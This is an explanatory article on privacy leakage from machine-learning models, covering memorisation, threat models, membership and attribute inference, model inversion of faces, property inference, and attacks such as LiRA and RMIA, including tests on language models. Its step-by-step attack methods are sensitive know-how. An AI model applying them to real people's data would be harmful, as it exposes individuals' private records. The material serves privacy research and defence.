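# How model parameters leak information about training data, and why differential privacy became the standard defence

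## How training leaves traces of individual records in a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers using a collection of records, such as labelled photographs, patients' rows in a hospital table, or passages of text. Training is meant to capture patterns that hold beyond those records, but the parameters also pick up traces of individual records, which an outsider with access to the model can sometimes detect. Depending on the model, they may be able to tell that a certain patient's row was in the training data, or recover a passage of text word for word. Researchers have proposed many defences, of which differential privacy became the standard. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of training.

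### One training step

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x for an input x. If w = 3 and a record has x = 2 and the correct answer y = 10, the model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. With half the squared error as the loss (the half only simplifies the arithmetic), the loss is 8.

The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Here it has a single entry, (prediction − answer) × x = (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. The entry is negative, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies each entry by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter. At a learning rate of 0.05, w becomes 3 − 0.05 × (−8) = 3.4. The prediction rises to 6.8 and the loss falls to 5.12. Full-scale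 training repeats this step many thousands of times on randomly drawn batches of records, with up to billions of parameters.

Had the record been x = 2, y = 4 instead, the gradient would have been +4 and the step would have ended at w = 2.8. So the value of w after the step depends on the record. With more parameters, the trace can be far more detailed. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) work through a linear model that starts with every parameter at zero and takes one step on a record whose label is 1. The resulting parameters equal the learning rate times the record. For example, a record (2, 5, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1 give the parameters (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which are the record at one-tenth scale. Later steps add the contributions of other records, until nobody could read the first one off by eye. Experiments are needed to find out whether somebody could still recover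 it by calculation.

### What counts as a leak

Any useful model reveals something about the people in its training data because it reveals something about people in general. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, imagines a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker, sees her insurance premiums rise as a result, and the finding harms her whether or not the study included her data. A course text, *Differential Privacy*, makes the same point with the British Doctors Study, which linked smoking to lung cancer. About a third of British physicians declined to take part, but the smokers among them faced the same higher premiums as smokers who took part.

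A model leaks information about a person if it reveals something about them that it would not have revealed had it been trained without their record. Suppose an insurer uses a model to infer Mary's cancer risk from her smoking. This is not a leak, because a model trained without her record would have allowed the same inference. It would be a leak if the insurer could tell from the model that Mary was one of the cancer patients in the training data, and could not have told otherwise. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a formal guarantee.

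In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues turned the same idea into a measurement. Their attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to guess the missing part, such as a genotype. They score the attacker by how much better it does on people in the training data than on people from the general population. An attacker who does equally well on both has exploited a correlation that holds for everyone, and scores zero. Earlier work had mostly compared the attacker with someone who had no model, which counts facts about the population as leaks.

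The definition is deliberately narrow. Releasing a model that exposes smokers as a group to higher premiums may still be harmful, but the comparison does not measure that harm.

Training is random, so two runs on identical data can start from different initial values, or take the records in a different order, and end with different parameters. Measuring one record's effect therefore means comparing the distribution of models trained with it to the distribution of models trained without it. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, did this with a toy dataset of 1,181 records. They trained small neural networks with and without one chosen record and compared the probabilities the networks gave for a single query. The two distributions overlapped only partly, so a high enough probability was evidence that the record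 had been in the training data.

### Why accurate models memorise

Memorisation is the name for this effect when it concerns the model's behaviour on the record itself. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave it a definition for models that assign labels:

memorisation of a record = Pr[correct label, trained with the record] − Pr[correct label, trained without it]

If 95 of 100 models trained with a photograph label it correctly, and 10 of 100 models trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.85. For a typical photograph, the two proportions are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero.

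Lawyers and researchers on text generation often use "memorisation" more narrowly, to mean that a near-exact copy of a record can be recovered from the model. In *The Files are in the Computer*, a 2024 paper on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorisation in this sense happens during training and resides in the parameters, so a prompt can only extract a copy that is already there. They also stress that much of what a model learns is generalisation from many records, not memorisation. Even under the with-and-without definition, memorisation varies widely between records. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that memorisation of news articles grew with every additional pass over the data, yet 85% of the articles never had a memorisation score above 0.2.

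Feldman's long-tail argument is that, for many kinds of data, removing the remaining memorisation makes the model worse.

In real datasets, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of subgroups, for example different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so any finite sample will contain many subgroups exactly once. In Feldman's numerical example, a training set of n = 50,000 records is drawn from 50,000 subgroups, with the i-th most common occurring in proportion to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only one from their subgroup.

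Suppose a model cannot predict well on a subgroup until it has trained on an example from it. If the training data contains only one such example, no other record supports its label, so the model must memorise the label to fit it. Doing so lowers the model's error by something on the order of 1/n if roughly one in n future cases will belong to the subgroup, but barely lowers it if such cases will hardly ever recur. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a training algorithm can fit the useful lone records only by fitting the useless ones too, including some with wrong labels.

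Feldman puts a price on refusing:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone records the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the sample. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Ignoring all the lone records would raise the error by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so the increase is about 7 points, on top of a best achievable error of about 15%. If hardly any subgroups have a frequency near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible and the argument no longer applies.

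This theorem describes an idealised population, so Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the effect in real data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each photograph was missing from about 30% of the subsets, which let them estimate its memorisation score without retraining for every photograph separately. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or higher. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing a random set of the same size. Stronger evidence came from 1,298 test photographs whose correct labelling depended significantly on only one training photograph. In most of the pairs they inspected, the two photographs were clearly alike. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class,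 memorisation played a much smaller part, as the theory predicts.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and added an output layer to predict it. The layer could succeed only if the network's internal representation distinguished individual images, and the researchers penalised the network whenever it did. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5% on the full ImageNet, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a much smaller image set, and did not help on reduced portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet altered so that many classes had few examples, the penalised network could no longer predict those classes.

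So memorisation is not always useful, and its value seems to lie in the thinly sampled parts of the data, as Feldman argued. The ImageNet gain is weaker evidence against him than it appears, because the penalty acted only on the last layer and memorisation moved into earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, they suppressed memorisation throughout the network, and the gain disappeared.

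Feldman's result concerns labels, which are often the least private part of a record. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended it to whole records. In one of their tasks, each record is a string of bits. Members of a subgroup share a few fixed bits, and the rest are uniformly random. Only the fixed bits help to recognise other members, but a training algorithm that has seen just one member cannot determine which bits are fixed, so the model has to store nearly the whole record.

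On such tasks, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy provably produces a model that holds on the order of n × d bits of information about its training set, a constant fraction of the total. This count excludes whatever an observer could know from a perfect description of the population, so it is similar in spirit to comparing models trained with and without a record. In experiments on synthetic data of this kind, an attacker who could only query the trained model recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the lone records.

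It is unsettled how far this result applies to hospital tables or web text. The proof bounds the information in the model but does not show that an efficient attacker can always extract it. It also assumes that the subgroups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. Memorisation also becomes less necessary with more data. If the subgroups are equally common and there are as many records as subgroups, about 37% of the records are alone in their subgroup. Once the sample is larger by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of subgroups, probably none are. In a long-tailed population, however, a larger sample keeps turning up rarer subgroups, so real collections may never reach that point. A later paper, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), again finds memorisation necessary in high-dimensional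 settings where only one training record is relevant, while the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results extend to typical datasets.

If the argument holds even approximately, the records a model most needs to memorise for accuracy are the unusual ones, such as that of the only patient with a rare combination of conditions. A leak would also harm the people in these records most, and we can expect a defence that suppresses memorisation to reduce accuracy on cases like theirs.

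### What overfitting explains, and what it misses

A more familiar explanation of leaks is overfitting, which means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. Yeom and colleagues proved that for some simple attacks the attacker's advantage grows in direct proportion to this gap, and their experiments on real data supported this. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) was an early demonstration that outsiders can tell whether a record was in the training data by querying a model. It also links the attack's success to the gap, but adds that overfitting is not the only reason the attack works.

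A model can expose a few people even when the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data is small, because the gap is an average. Feldman showed that the expected gap equals the average memorisation score over the training records. Suppose that 16 records out of 20,000 have a score of 0.9 and the rest have zero. The expected gap is then 0.07 of a percentage point, which no developer would notice, even though the 16 people are exposed.

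Long and colleagues picked out 16 vulnerable images from 20,000 MNIST digits and attacked networks that did not overfit by the usual measures. In about 74% of the networks, they could infer that such an image had been in the training data, and these inferences were correct 93% of the time. For records of cancer patients, the attack worked in only about 3% of the models, with 89% precision. L2 regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that keeps parameters small, did not reliably prevent the leak. One MNIST image remained detectable, without error, in 34% of the regularised networks. Long and colleagues trace the leak to a record's unique influence, meaning an effect on the model that no other plausible record would have produced. If many records share an effect, an attacker cannot attribute it to any one of them, however strong it is.

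The one-step model of Ranade and Sahai is an extreme example, although their subject is generalisation, not privacy. Suppose the training record has one informative coordinate with a squared value of 100 and many uninformative ones whose squares add up to 1,000. With the learning rate that is best for new data, the squared error on new data is about 0.09, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. On the training record, the model predicts 10 instead of 1, a squared error of 81. Error is therefore much lower on new data than on the training record, the opposite of overfitting, but the parameters are still a scaled copy of that record.

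Memorisation can also begin before the late stage of training, when overfitting usually sets in. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They tracked text sequences that the finished model could continue word for word and comparable sequences that it could not. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on the two groups diverged within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training and well before the model's performance on basic grammar levelled off. This held even for sequences that occurred five times or fewer in the training data.

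They also simulated a training step on each sequence and measured how directly the resulting update pointed towards reproducing that sequence, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The memorised sequences averaged 0.25 or more, and the others about 0.18. Each group had only 32 sequences, but the pattern fits the mechanism in the worked example, where a record moves the parameters through its own gradient.

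These traces become a practical problem when someone trains a model on personal data and lets others use it. A hospital with 50,000 patients' scans might keep the model on its own server and answer queries, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. It might also train a shared model with other hospitals, sending out gradients or parameter updates but not the scans. In each case, it has to work out what more an outsider could learn about a patient if that patient's scan is used in training than if it is left out.

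## Deciding which attackers to defend against

Whether the hospital's model is safe depends on who might attack it. A model that reveals little to someone sending it queries may still reveal information about a patient to someone who can read its parameters. Every privacy test or guarantee therefore assumes a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see or do, what they already know and what they want to find out. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the definitions that researchers had used and found that small differences between variants of the same attack could substantially change the results. A claim that a model is "safe against membership inference" means little without those details.

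### What the attacker can see or do

| What the attacker gets | Where this happens |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels only | A spam filter that sorts mail without showing a score |
| A probability for each label | An online service that charges per query |
| The parameters | A model that anyone can download, or one that runs on customers' phones |
| Several checkpoints (copies saved at different times) | A developer publishes intermediate or updated versions |
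| Gradients or parameter updates | The server in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only these |
| The power to add training data | A participant in federated learning, or a member of the public whose data the developer collects |

Researchers call access black-box if an attacker can only query the model, and white-box if the attacker can also read its parameters. White-box access includes everything black-box access offers, because anyone with the parameters can run the model. A query service can hide the model's probabilities or cap the number of queries, but the hospital cannot impose such limits on a file that people have already downloaded. Even a query service may not keep attackers limited to black-box access, because, as Salem and colleagues point out, an attacker who manages to copy the model through its answers can then examine the copy's parameters.

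Definitions of white-box access vary. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, include the full training set in white-box access, so they consider the white-box attacker unrealistic outside a developer's own tests. If the term covers only access to the model, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, can be a white-box attacker.

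An attacker with access to several checkpoints may learn about a patient who has withdrawn consent. If the hospital retrains without that patient's scan and publishes the new version, anyone who kept the old one can compare the two for signs of what changed. Other attackers can add records to the training data. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, studied attackers who do this to make the finished model reveal more about everyone else's data.

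### What the attacker already knows

Some attackers start with little more than a person's name. Many have data that resemble the training set, such as scans from another hospital. They can train reference models on these data, with and without a given record, to learn how the record changes a model. The informed attacker, the extreme case, knows every training record except one. Few real attackers know nearly that much, but a defence that withstands the informed attacker also withstands anyone who has the same access and knows less.

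A tester also has to decide whose records to try. Testing randomly chosen patients measures the average risk, which, like the generalisation gap, can be low even when a few people are exposed. To find the worst case, the tester lets the attacker choose the target. The tester must then decide whether the target is a record or a person. If a patient contributed ten scans, detecting that the hospital used any of them is easier than detecting that it used one particular scan.

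### Membership inference as a game

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain infection, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the task as a game, in a style borrowed from cryptography:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
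2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they draw a record from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger shows the record, with its correct label, to the attacker, who can query the model and draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses heads or tails, and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. Researchers often measure how much the model helps the attacker by calculating the attacker's advantage, which is 2 × Pr[win] − 1. Winning 60% of the time gives an advantage of 0.2.

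Members and non-members should come from the same population. Suppose the hospital trained on scans from 2020 and the tester uses scans from 2024 as non-members. An attacker could then win by recognising the newer scanner, even if the model had memorised nothing. Salem and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage in such a game is at most the sum of two parts, one from detecting membership and one from telling the populations apart.

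The rule that non-members must lie outside the training set can cause a similar problem if records repeat. If copies of one record make up half the population, that record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it will almost never come up as a non-member. An attacker who says "member" whenever it appears and "non-member" otherwise wins about 75% of the time without looking at the model.

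### Whether one kind of leak implies another

Attackers may have goals other than inferring membership. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and wants the rest. In property inference, they want a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of smokers in it. In extraction, they try to make a generative model output training data verbatim or nearly so. Reconstruction covers any method of recovering a training record.

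Membership inference is usually easier than reconstruction for an attacker with the same access and knowledge, because the attacker already has the record and only needs to learn whether it was in the training data. A good membership test can also help with harder attacks. If an attacker knows everything about a patient except which of three variants of a gene they carry, the attacker can complete the record in three ways and test each one. In general, a membership attack can be turned into an attribute attack with at least the same advantage divided by the number of possible values. The corresponding result for whole records divides by the number of possible records. A record with 40 yes-or-no fields has about a trillion possible versions, so the guaranteed advantage is close to zero.

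A defender needs to know whether resistance to one attack implies resistance to others. A limit on the membership attacker's advantage also limits attribute inference. It does not rule out reconstruction by an informed attacker, who knows much more than the membership attacker. Salem and colleagues show that resistance to membership inference does imply resistance to reconstruction when the membership attacker has matching knowledge. Resistance to property inference neither guarantees resistance to the other attacks nor follows from it.

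Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that an attacker can recover many records at once by testing candidates. The attacker lists candidate records, and the training set is then drawn at random from that list. The list has n²/δ entries, where n is the number of training records and δ is the chance of failure the attacker will accept. With 10,000 training records and a 1% chance of failure, that makes 10 billion candidates. The attacker runs a membership test on all of them and keeps the ones the test flags. To avoid false positives among so many candidates, the test may flag only about one non-member in a trillion. If it also recognises half the members, the attacker recovers about 5,000 training records and, most likely, no non-members.

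A real attacker cannot design the population a hospital's patients come from, or list every possible scan. Levi and Dagan remove the need for a full list in a class of learning problems called stochastic convex optimisation. They prove that if an algorithm is accurate on every population, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct training data on at least one. But the number of values in each record must grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of training records. Ignoring constants, 100 training records would need 10¹⁶ values each. The theorem therefore does not mean that outsiders can recover scans from every model that leaks membership. The danger is more immediate when the attacker is missing only a short field, such as a four-digit PIN, and can try every possibility.

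### Missing attributes and recovered faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) gave an early demonstration of attribute inference, using warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. The researchers fitted a linear dosing model to data from 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. Their attacker could query the model and knew a patient's stable dose, basic facts such as age and weight, and how common each genetic variant was. The attacker ran the model with each possible genotype and favoured those that were common and gave a dose close to the patient's stable dose. Fredrikson and colleagues named this model inversion because it works back from a model's output to its inputs.

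The attack guessed genetic markers with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% without the model. A model trained specifically to predict the markers did only about 5 points better. The attack was only about 4% more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients. Most of its success came from a link between genotype and dose that holds for everyone, so leaving a patient out of the training data would have done very little to protect them.

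Comparing attacks with a guess based on how common each variant is also makes them look stronger than they are. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared them instead with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in missing values from the known ones. Earlier attacks revealed no more than imputation did, given the same knowledge of the population. The two then built a white-box attack that looks for neurons whose activity tracks the sensitive value, and tried to pick out Hispanic patients from hospital records in Texas. They checked the 100 patients each method was most confident about:

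| Records the attacker already had | Imputation, no model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% right | 64% right |
| 500 | 39% right | 51% right |
| 50 | 24% right | 50% right |

The model was most useful to an attacker who knew little about the population, because it had learned the population's patterns. It exposed people outside the training data as much as those in it, so critics regard such results as ordinary statistical inference. Jayaraman and Evans also cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who takes the opposite view: a model that allows more accurate guesses about a person creates a privacy risk, whether or not that person was in the training data. As with Mary's insurance premiums, a defence that hides individual records will not prevent such harm. The hospital would have to restrict who can use the model, or not release it.

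Other inversion attacks do expose training records in particular. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions. Users of an online service had built these trees from lifestyle surveys. The warfarin method did badly on them, wrongly concluding almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornography in the past year. But the downloadable trees also listed how many survey respondents had followed each path. With these counts, the attack on two trees produced no false positives for people in the training data and was much less precise for everyone else, which shows that the trees leaked information about the people they were trained on.

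The same paper describes an attack that recovers faces from recognition models that return a confidence score for each name. The attacker starts with only a name and repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the score for that name. Workers who were shown an image recovered from the simplest of three models picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers did so about 95% of the time. The two more complex models gave worse images, but workers still did far better than chance.

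These images show what the model associates with a name, and are not copies of particular photographs. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that modern inversion attacks still worked on face-recognition models trained on photographs with more than 97% of their pixels deleted. The attacks failed on networks that had memorised photographs with randomly shuffled names, which suggests that the attacks exploit general features rather than memorised images. A recovered face is still not a population fact. Removing one of Mary's photographs from the training data might change little, but removing all of them would leave the model with no entry for Mary to invert. Whether recovering her face counts as a leak depends on whether the aim is to protect each photograph or the person.

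### Properties of the whole dataset

Property inference can reveal facts that a data owner wants to keep secret, even when those facts aren't about any single record. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that can reveal whether the logged machines had been patched against two well-known security flaws.

A typical white-box attacker trains many networks, some on data with a given property and some on data without it, and then trains another model to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. One obstacle is that neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so equivalent networks can have their parameters in very different orders. Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared three remedies: sorting the parameters into a standard order, treating the network as a graph,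 and treating it as a group of unordered sets, which worked best. In tests on synthetic data, US census records and handwritten digits, the attack could recover the conditions under which the data had been produced, or a bias in the dataset, from the parameters and architecture alone.

A property of the training set need not hold for the wider population. The share of smokers in a hospital's training set may differ from the national share, and the hospital may have reasons to hide it. But removing one patient barely changes that share, so learning it reveals almost nothing about any individual. An exception is inferring a property such as "the data include this person's records", which is membership inference.

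### Scoring an attack

Most membership attacks give each record a score and flag it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members correctly flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly flagged. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 | 100 |
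| Non-members flagged | 4,000 | 1 |
| TPR | 60% | 1% |
| FPR | 40% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy over all 20,000 | 60% | 50.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 99% |

B identifies 100 patients with near certainty, even though its overall accuracy is barely better than a coin toss. A is a moderate threat when judged by accuracy, but an insurer who acted on its flags would be wrong four times in ten.

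Real attackers rarely face equal numbers of members and non-members. If the insurer has a list of a million people that includes the 10,000 members, A flags 402,000 people, of whom about 1.5% are members. B flags about 199, of whom half are members. Their TPRs and FPRs are the same as with equal numbers, so Carlini and colleagues prefer these rates to the share of flags that are correct.

Another common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots an attack's TPR against its FPR at every threshold. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. A's AUC is 0.60 if it gives only a yes or no, and B's is about 0.505 if it cannot distinguish among the people it leaves unflagged. The AUC therefore ranks A above B, as accuracy does, because most of its weight is on false positive rates too high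 to be useful in practice.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. This has become the convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026) reports the AUC only as a supplement. But measuring a low FPR accurately requires many non-members. If an attack wrongly flags one non-member out of 10,000, its true FPR could be several times higher than 0.01%.

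The choice of score can determine whether an attack appears to work. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and flagged the images on which its loss was lowest as members. This attack was 60% accurate, but at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes another experiment, in which about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so no threshold could flag any members without an FPR of about 33%. Some images are easy to classify, and a model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

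## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Some records are easy to predict, so a model can have a low loss on a patient's scan without having trained on it. Membership tests differ mainly in how well they account for how easy each record is, and in how many extra models the tester must train to do so.

### Loss thresholds and the first reference models

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a record and labels the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. It needs one query and no extra models. Yeom and colleagues also analysed a randomised version, in which the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, where B is the largest possible loss. The attacker gives this answer more often for new records than for training records. The difference is the attacker's advantage, and it equals the generalisation gap, which measures overfitting, divided by B.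 Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and a model is 100% accurate on its training data and 90% accurate on new data. The advantage is 0.1, so the attacker guesses correctly 55% of the time if members and non-members are equally likely.

A single threshold makes no allowance for easy records, which is why this attack could not confidently identify any members on CIFAR-10.

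*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* replaces the threshold with a trained classifier. The attacker trains several reference models on data like the target's, then queries each one with its own training records and an equal number of records left out of its training. The attacker knows which outputs came from members, so they can train a classifier to recognise them and apply it to the target model's outputs. This works to the extent that similar models trained on similar data behave alike. The classifier can pick up subtler patterns than a low loss, but it still can't detect whether a particular scan is unusually easy.

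### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, uses reference models to learn what to expect for each record separately:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Compute each model's score on the record, such as its loss. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the record (mean μ_in, standard deviation σ_in) and another to the rest (μ_out, σ_out).
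3. Compute the target model's score s on the same record, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out), where N(s; μ, σ) = exp(−(s − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

4. Answer "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold chosen to give an acceptable false positive rate.

Suppose the loss on Mary's scan averages 1.0 in models trained with it (standard deviation 0.3) and 2.0 in models trained without it (standard deviation 0.4). The target model's loss is 1.2. At that loss, the normal curve for models trained with the scan has a height of about 1.065, and the curve for models trained without it has a height of about 0.135, so Λ ≈ 7.9. A loss of 1.2 is therefore nearly eight times as likely if the model trained on the scan as if it did not. This raises a prior membership probability of 50% to 89%, and one of 1% to about 7%.

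An easy scan might have an average loss of 0.10 when the model was trained on it and 0.12 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the target model's loss on the scan is 0.10, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the scan was in the training data. A loss threshold would still rank this scan as more likely to be a member than Mary's.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the exact likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate for a given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces a whole model to one score and assumes the scores are normally distributed. The losses of image classifiers are not, so Carlini and colleagues use log(p / (1 − p)) as the score, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, because this score is close to normally distributed.

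The tester can use the same reference models for every record if each model trains on a random half of the data, because each record is then in about half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for CIFAR-10. Each took about six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take roughly 26 hours.

They also re-ran older attacks under the same conditions. One of these, which Sablayrolles and colleagues published in 2019, already used reference models to set a separate loss threshold for each record.

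| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on reference models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The models stayed the same while the attacks improved. A developer who tried only the first two attacks and found almost nothing at a low false positive rate would have wrongly concluded that the CIFAR-10 model did not reveal which records it was trained on. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

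An outside attacker may learn which record to test only after training the reference models. The offline version of LiRA handles this case by using only models trained without the record and measuring how unusual the target model's score on the record would be among theirs. Carlini and colleagues found that this lowered the true positive rate by at most a fifth at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but others who ran their code got much weaker results.

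### Getting by with fewer reference models

Training 256 reference models is feasible for a small image classifier, but training even a few may not be for a large model. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) proposed RMIA, which compensates for having few reference models by comparing the record being tested with other records from the population.

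For each record, the attacker divides the probability the target model gives to the correct label by the average probability the reference models give it. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.6 for Mary's scan, a ratio of 1.5. That alone proves little, because the target may simply be more confident than the reference models about everything. The attacker therefore computes the same ratio for other scans that were not in the training set. If five of them have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, Mary's exceeds four out of five, and her score is 0.8. In general:

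RMIA score of x = share of population records z for which ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ

Here γ is a margin of at least 1. With γ = 1, the attacker can also estimate the false positive rate from the score threshold. For example, flagging records that score 0.99 or more should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members.

With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.686, while offline LiRA had 0.532, which is barely better than guessing. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on data that included the target record, the two attacks were almost equal, at 0.723 and 0.720. RMIA also performed better than LiRA when the non-members came from a different image dataset, which matters to an attacker whose candidate records come from mixed sources.

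The score is coarse, however. A scan with a ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of 30 would both beat all five comparison scans and tie at 1. InfoRMIA, which Tao and Shokri (2026) present in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, removes such ties by averaging logarithms instead of counting wins:

InfoRMIA score of x = log ratio(x) − weighted average of log ratio(z)

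If the five comparison scans have equal weight, Mary's score is 0.41 − 0.13 = 0.28. When the attacker tests many records against one model, the second term is the same for all of them, so it does not affect their ranking. InfoRMIA's gain over RMIA then comes from its finer scale, and it is largest among the highest scores, where ties do the most harm. With four reference models and an FPR of 0.1%, InfoRMIA identified 5.8% of members on CIFAR-10 and 12.0% on a collection of news articles. RMIA identified 0% and at best 1.6%, and LiRA 0.1% and 1.8%. The differences in AUC were much smaller.

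### Language models trained from scratch

Early tests on large language models mostly did no better than guessing, but they also avoided training reference models because doing so takes a lot of compute. It was therefore unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained each one on a random half of a collection of web text containing up to 100 million passages, and used LiRA to attack models of the same kind.

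In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The attacks used 128 reference models because doubling that number hardly helped.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
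| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

When training data grew with model size, LiRA beat guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to the attack. When every model instead trained on the same 8.3 million passages, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate rose steadily with size. A larger model therefore seems to leak more only if its training data does not grow with it. It is uncertain how far this extends to today's leading models, which are far larger than any in the study.

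Repeating the training data made a clearer difference. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. Training it twice on half the data, for the same total amount of training, raised the AUC to 0.744. In a separate run, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not always rise with the AUC, and sometimes fell.

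Passages used late in training were generally easier to detect than earlier ones, and the most detectable passages tended to be long. But for many passages in the training set, LiRA was right only about half the time, and its result could flip if the model was trained on the same data in a different order.

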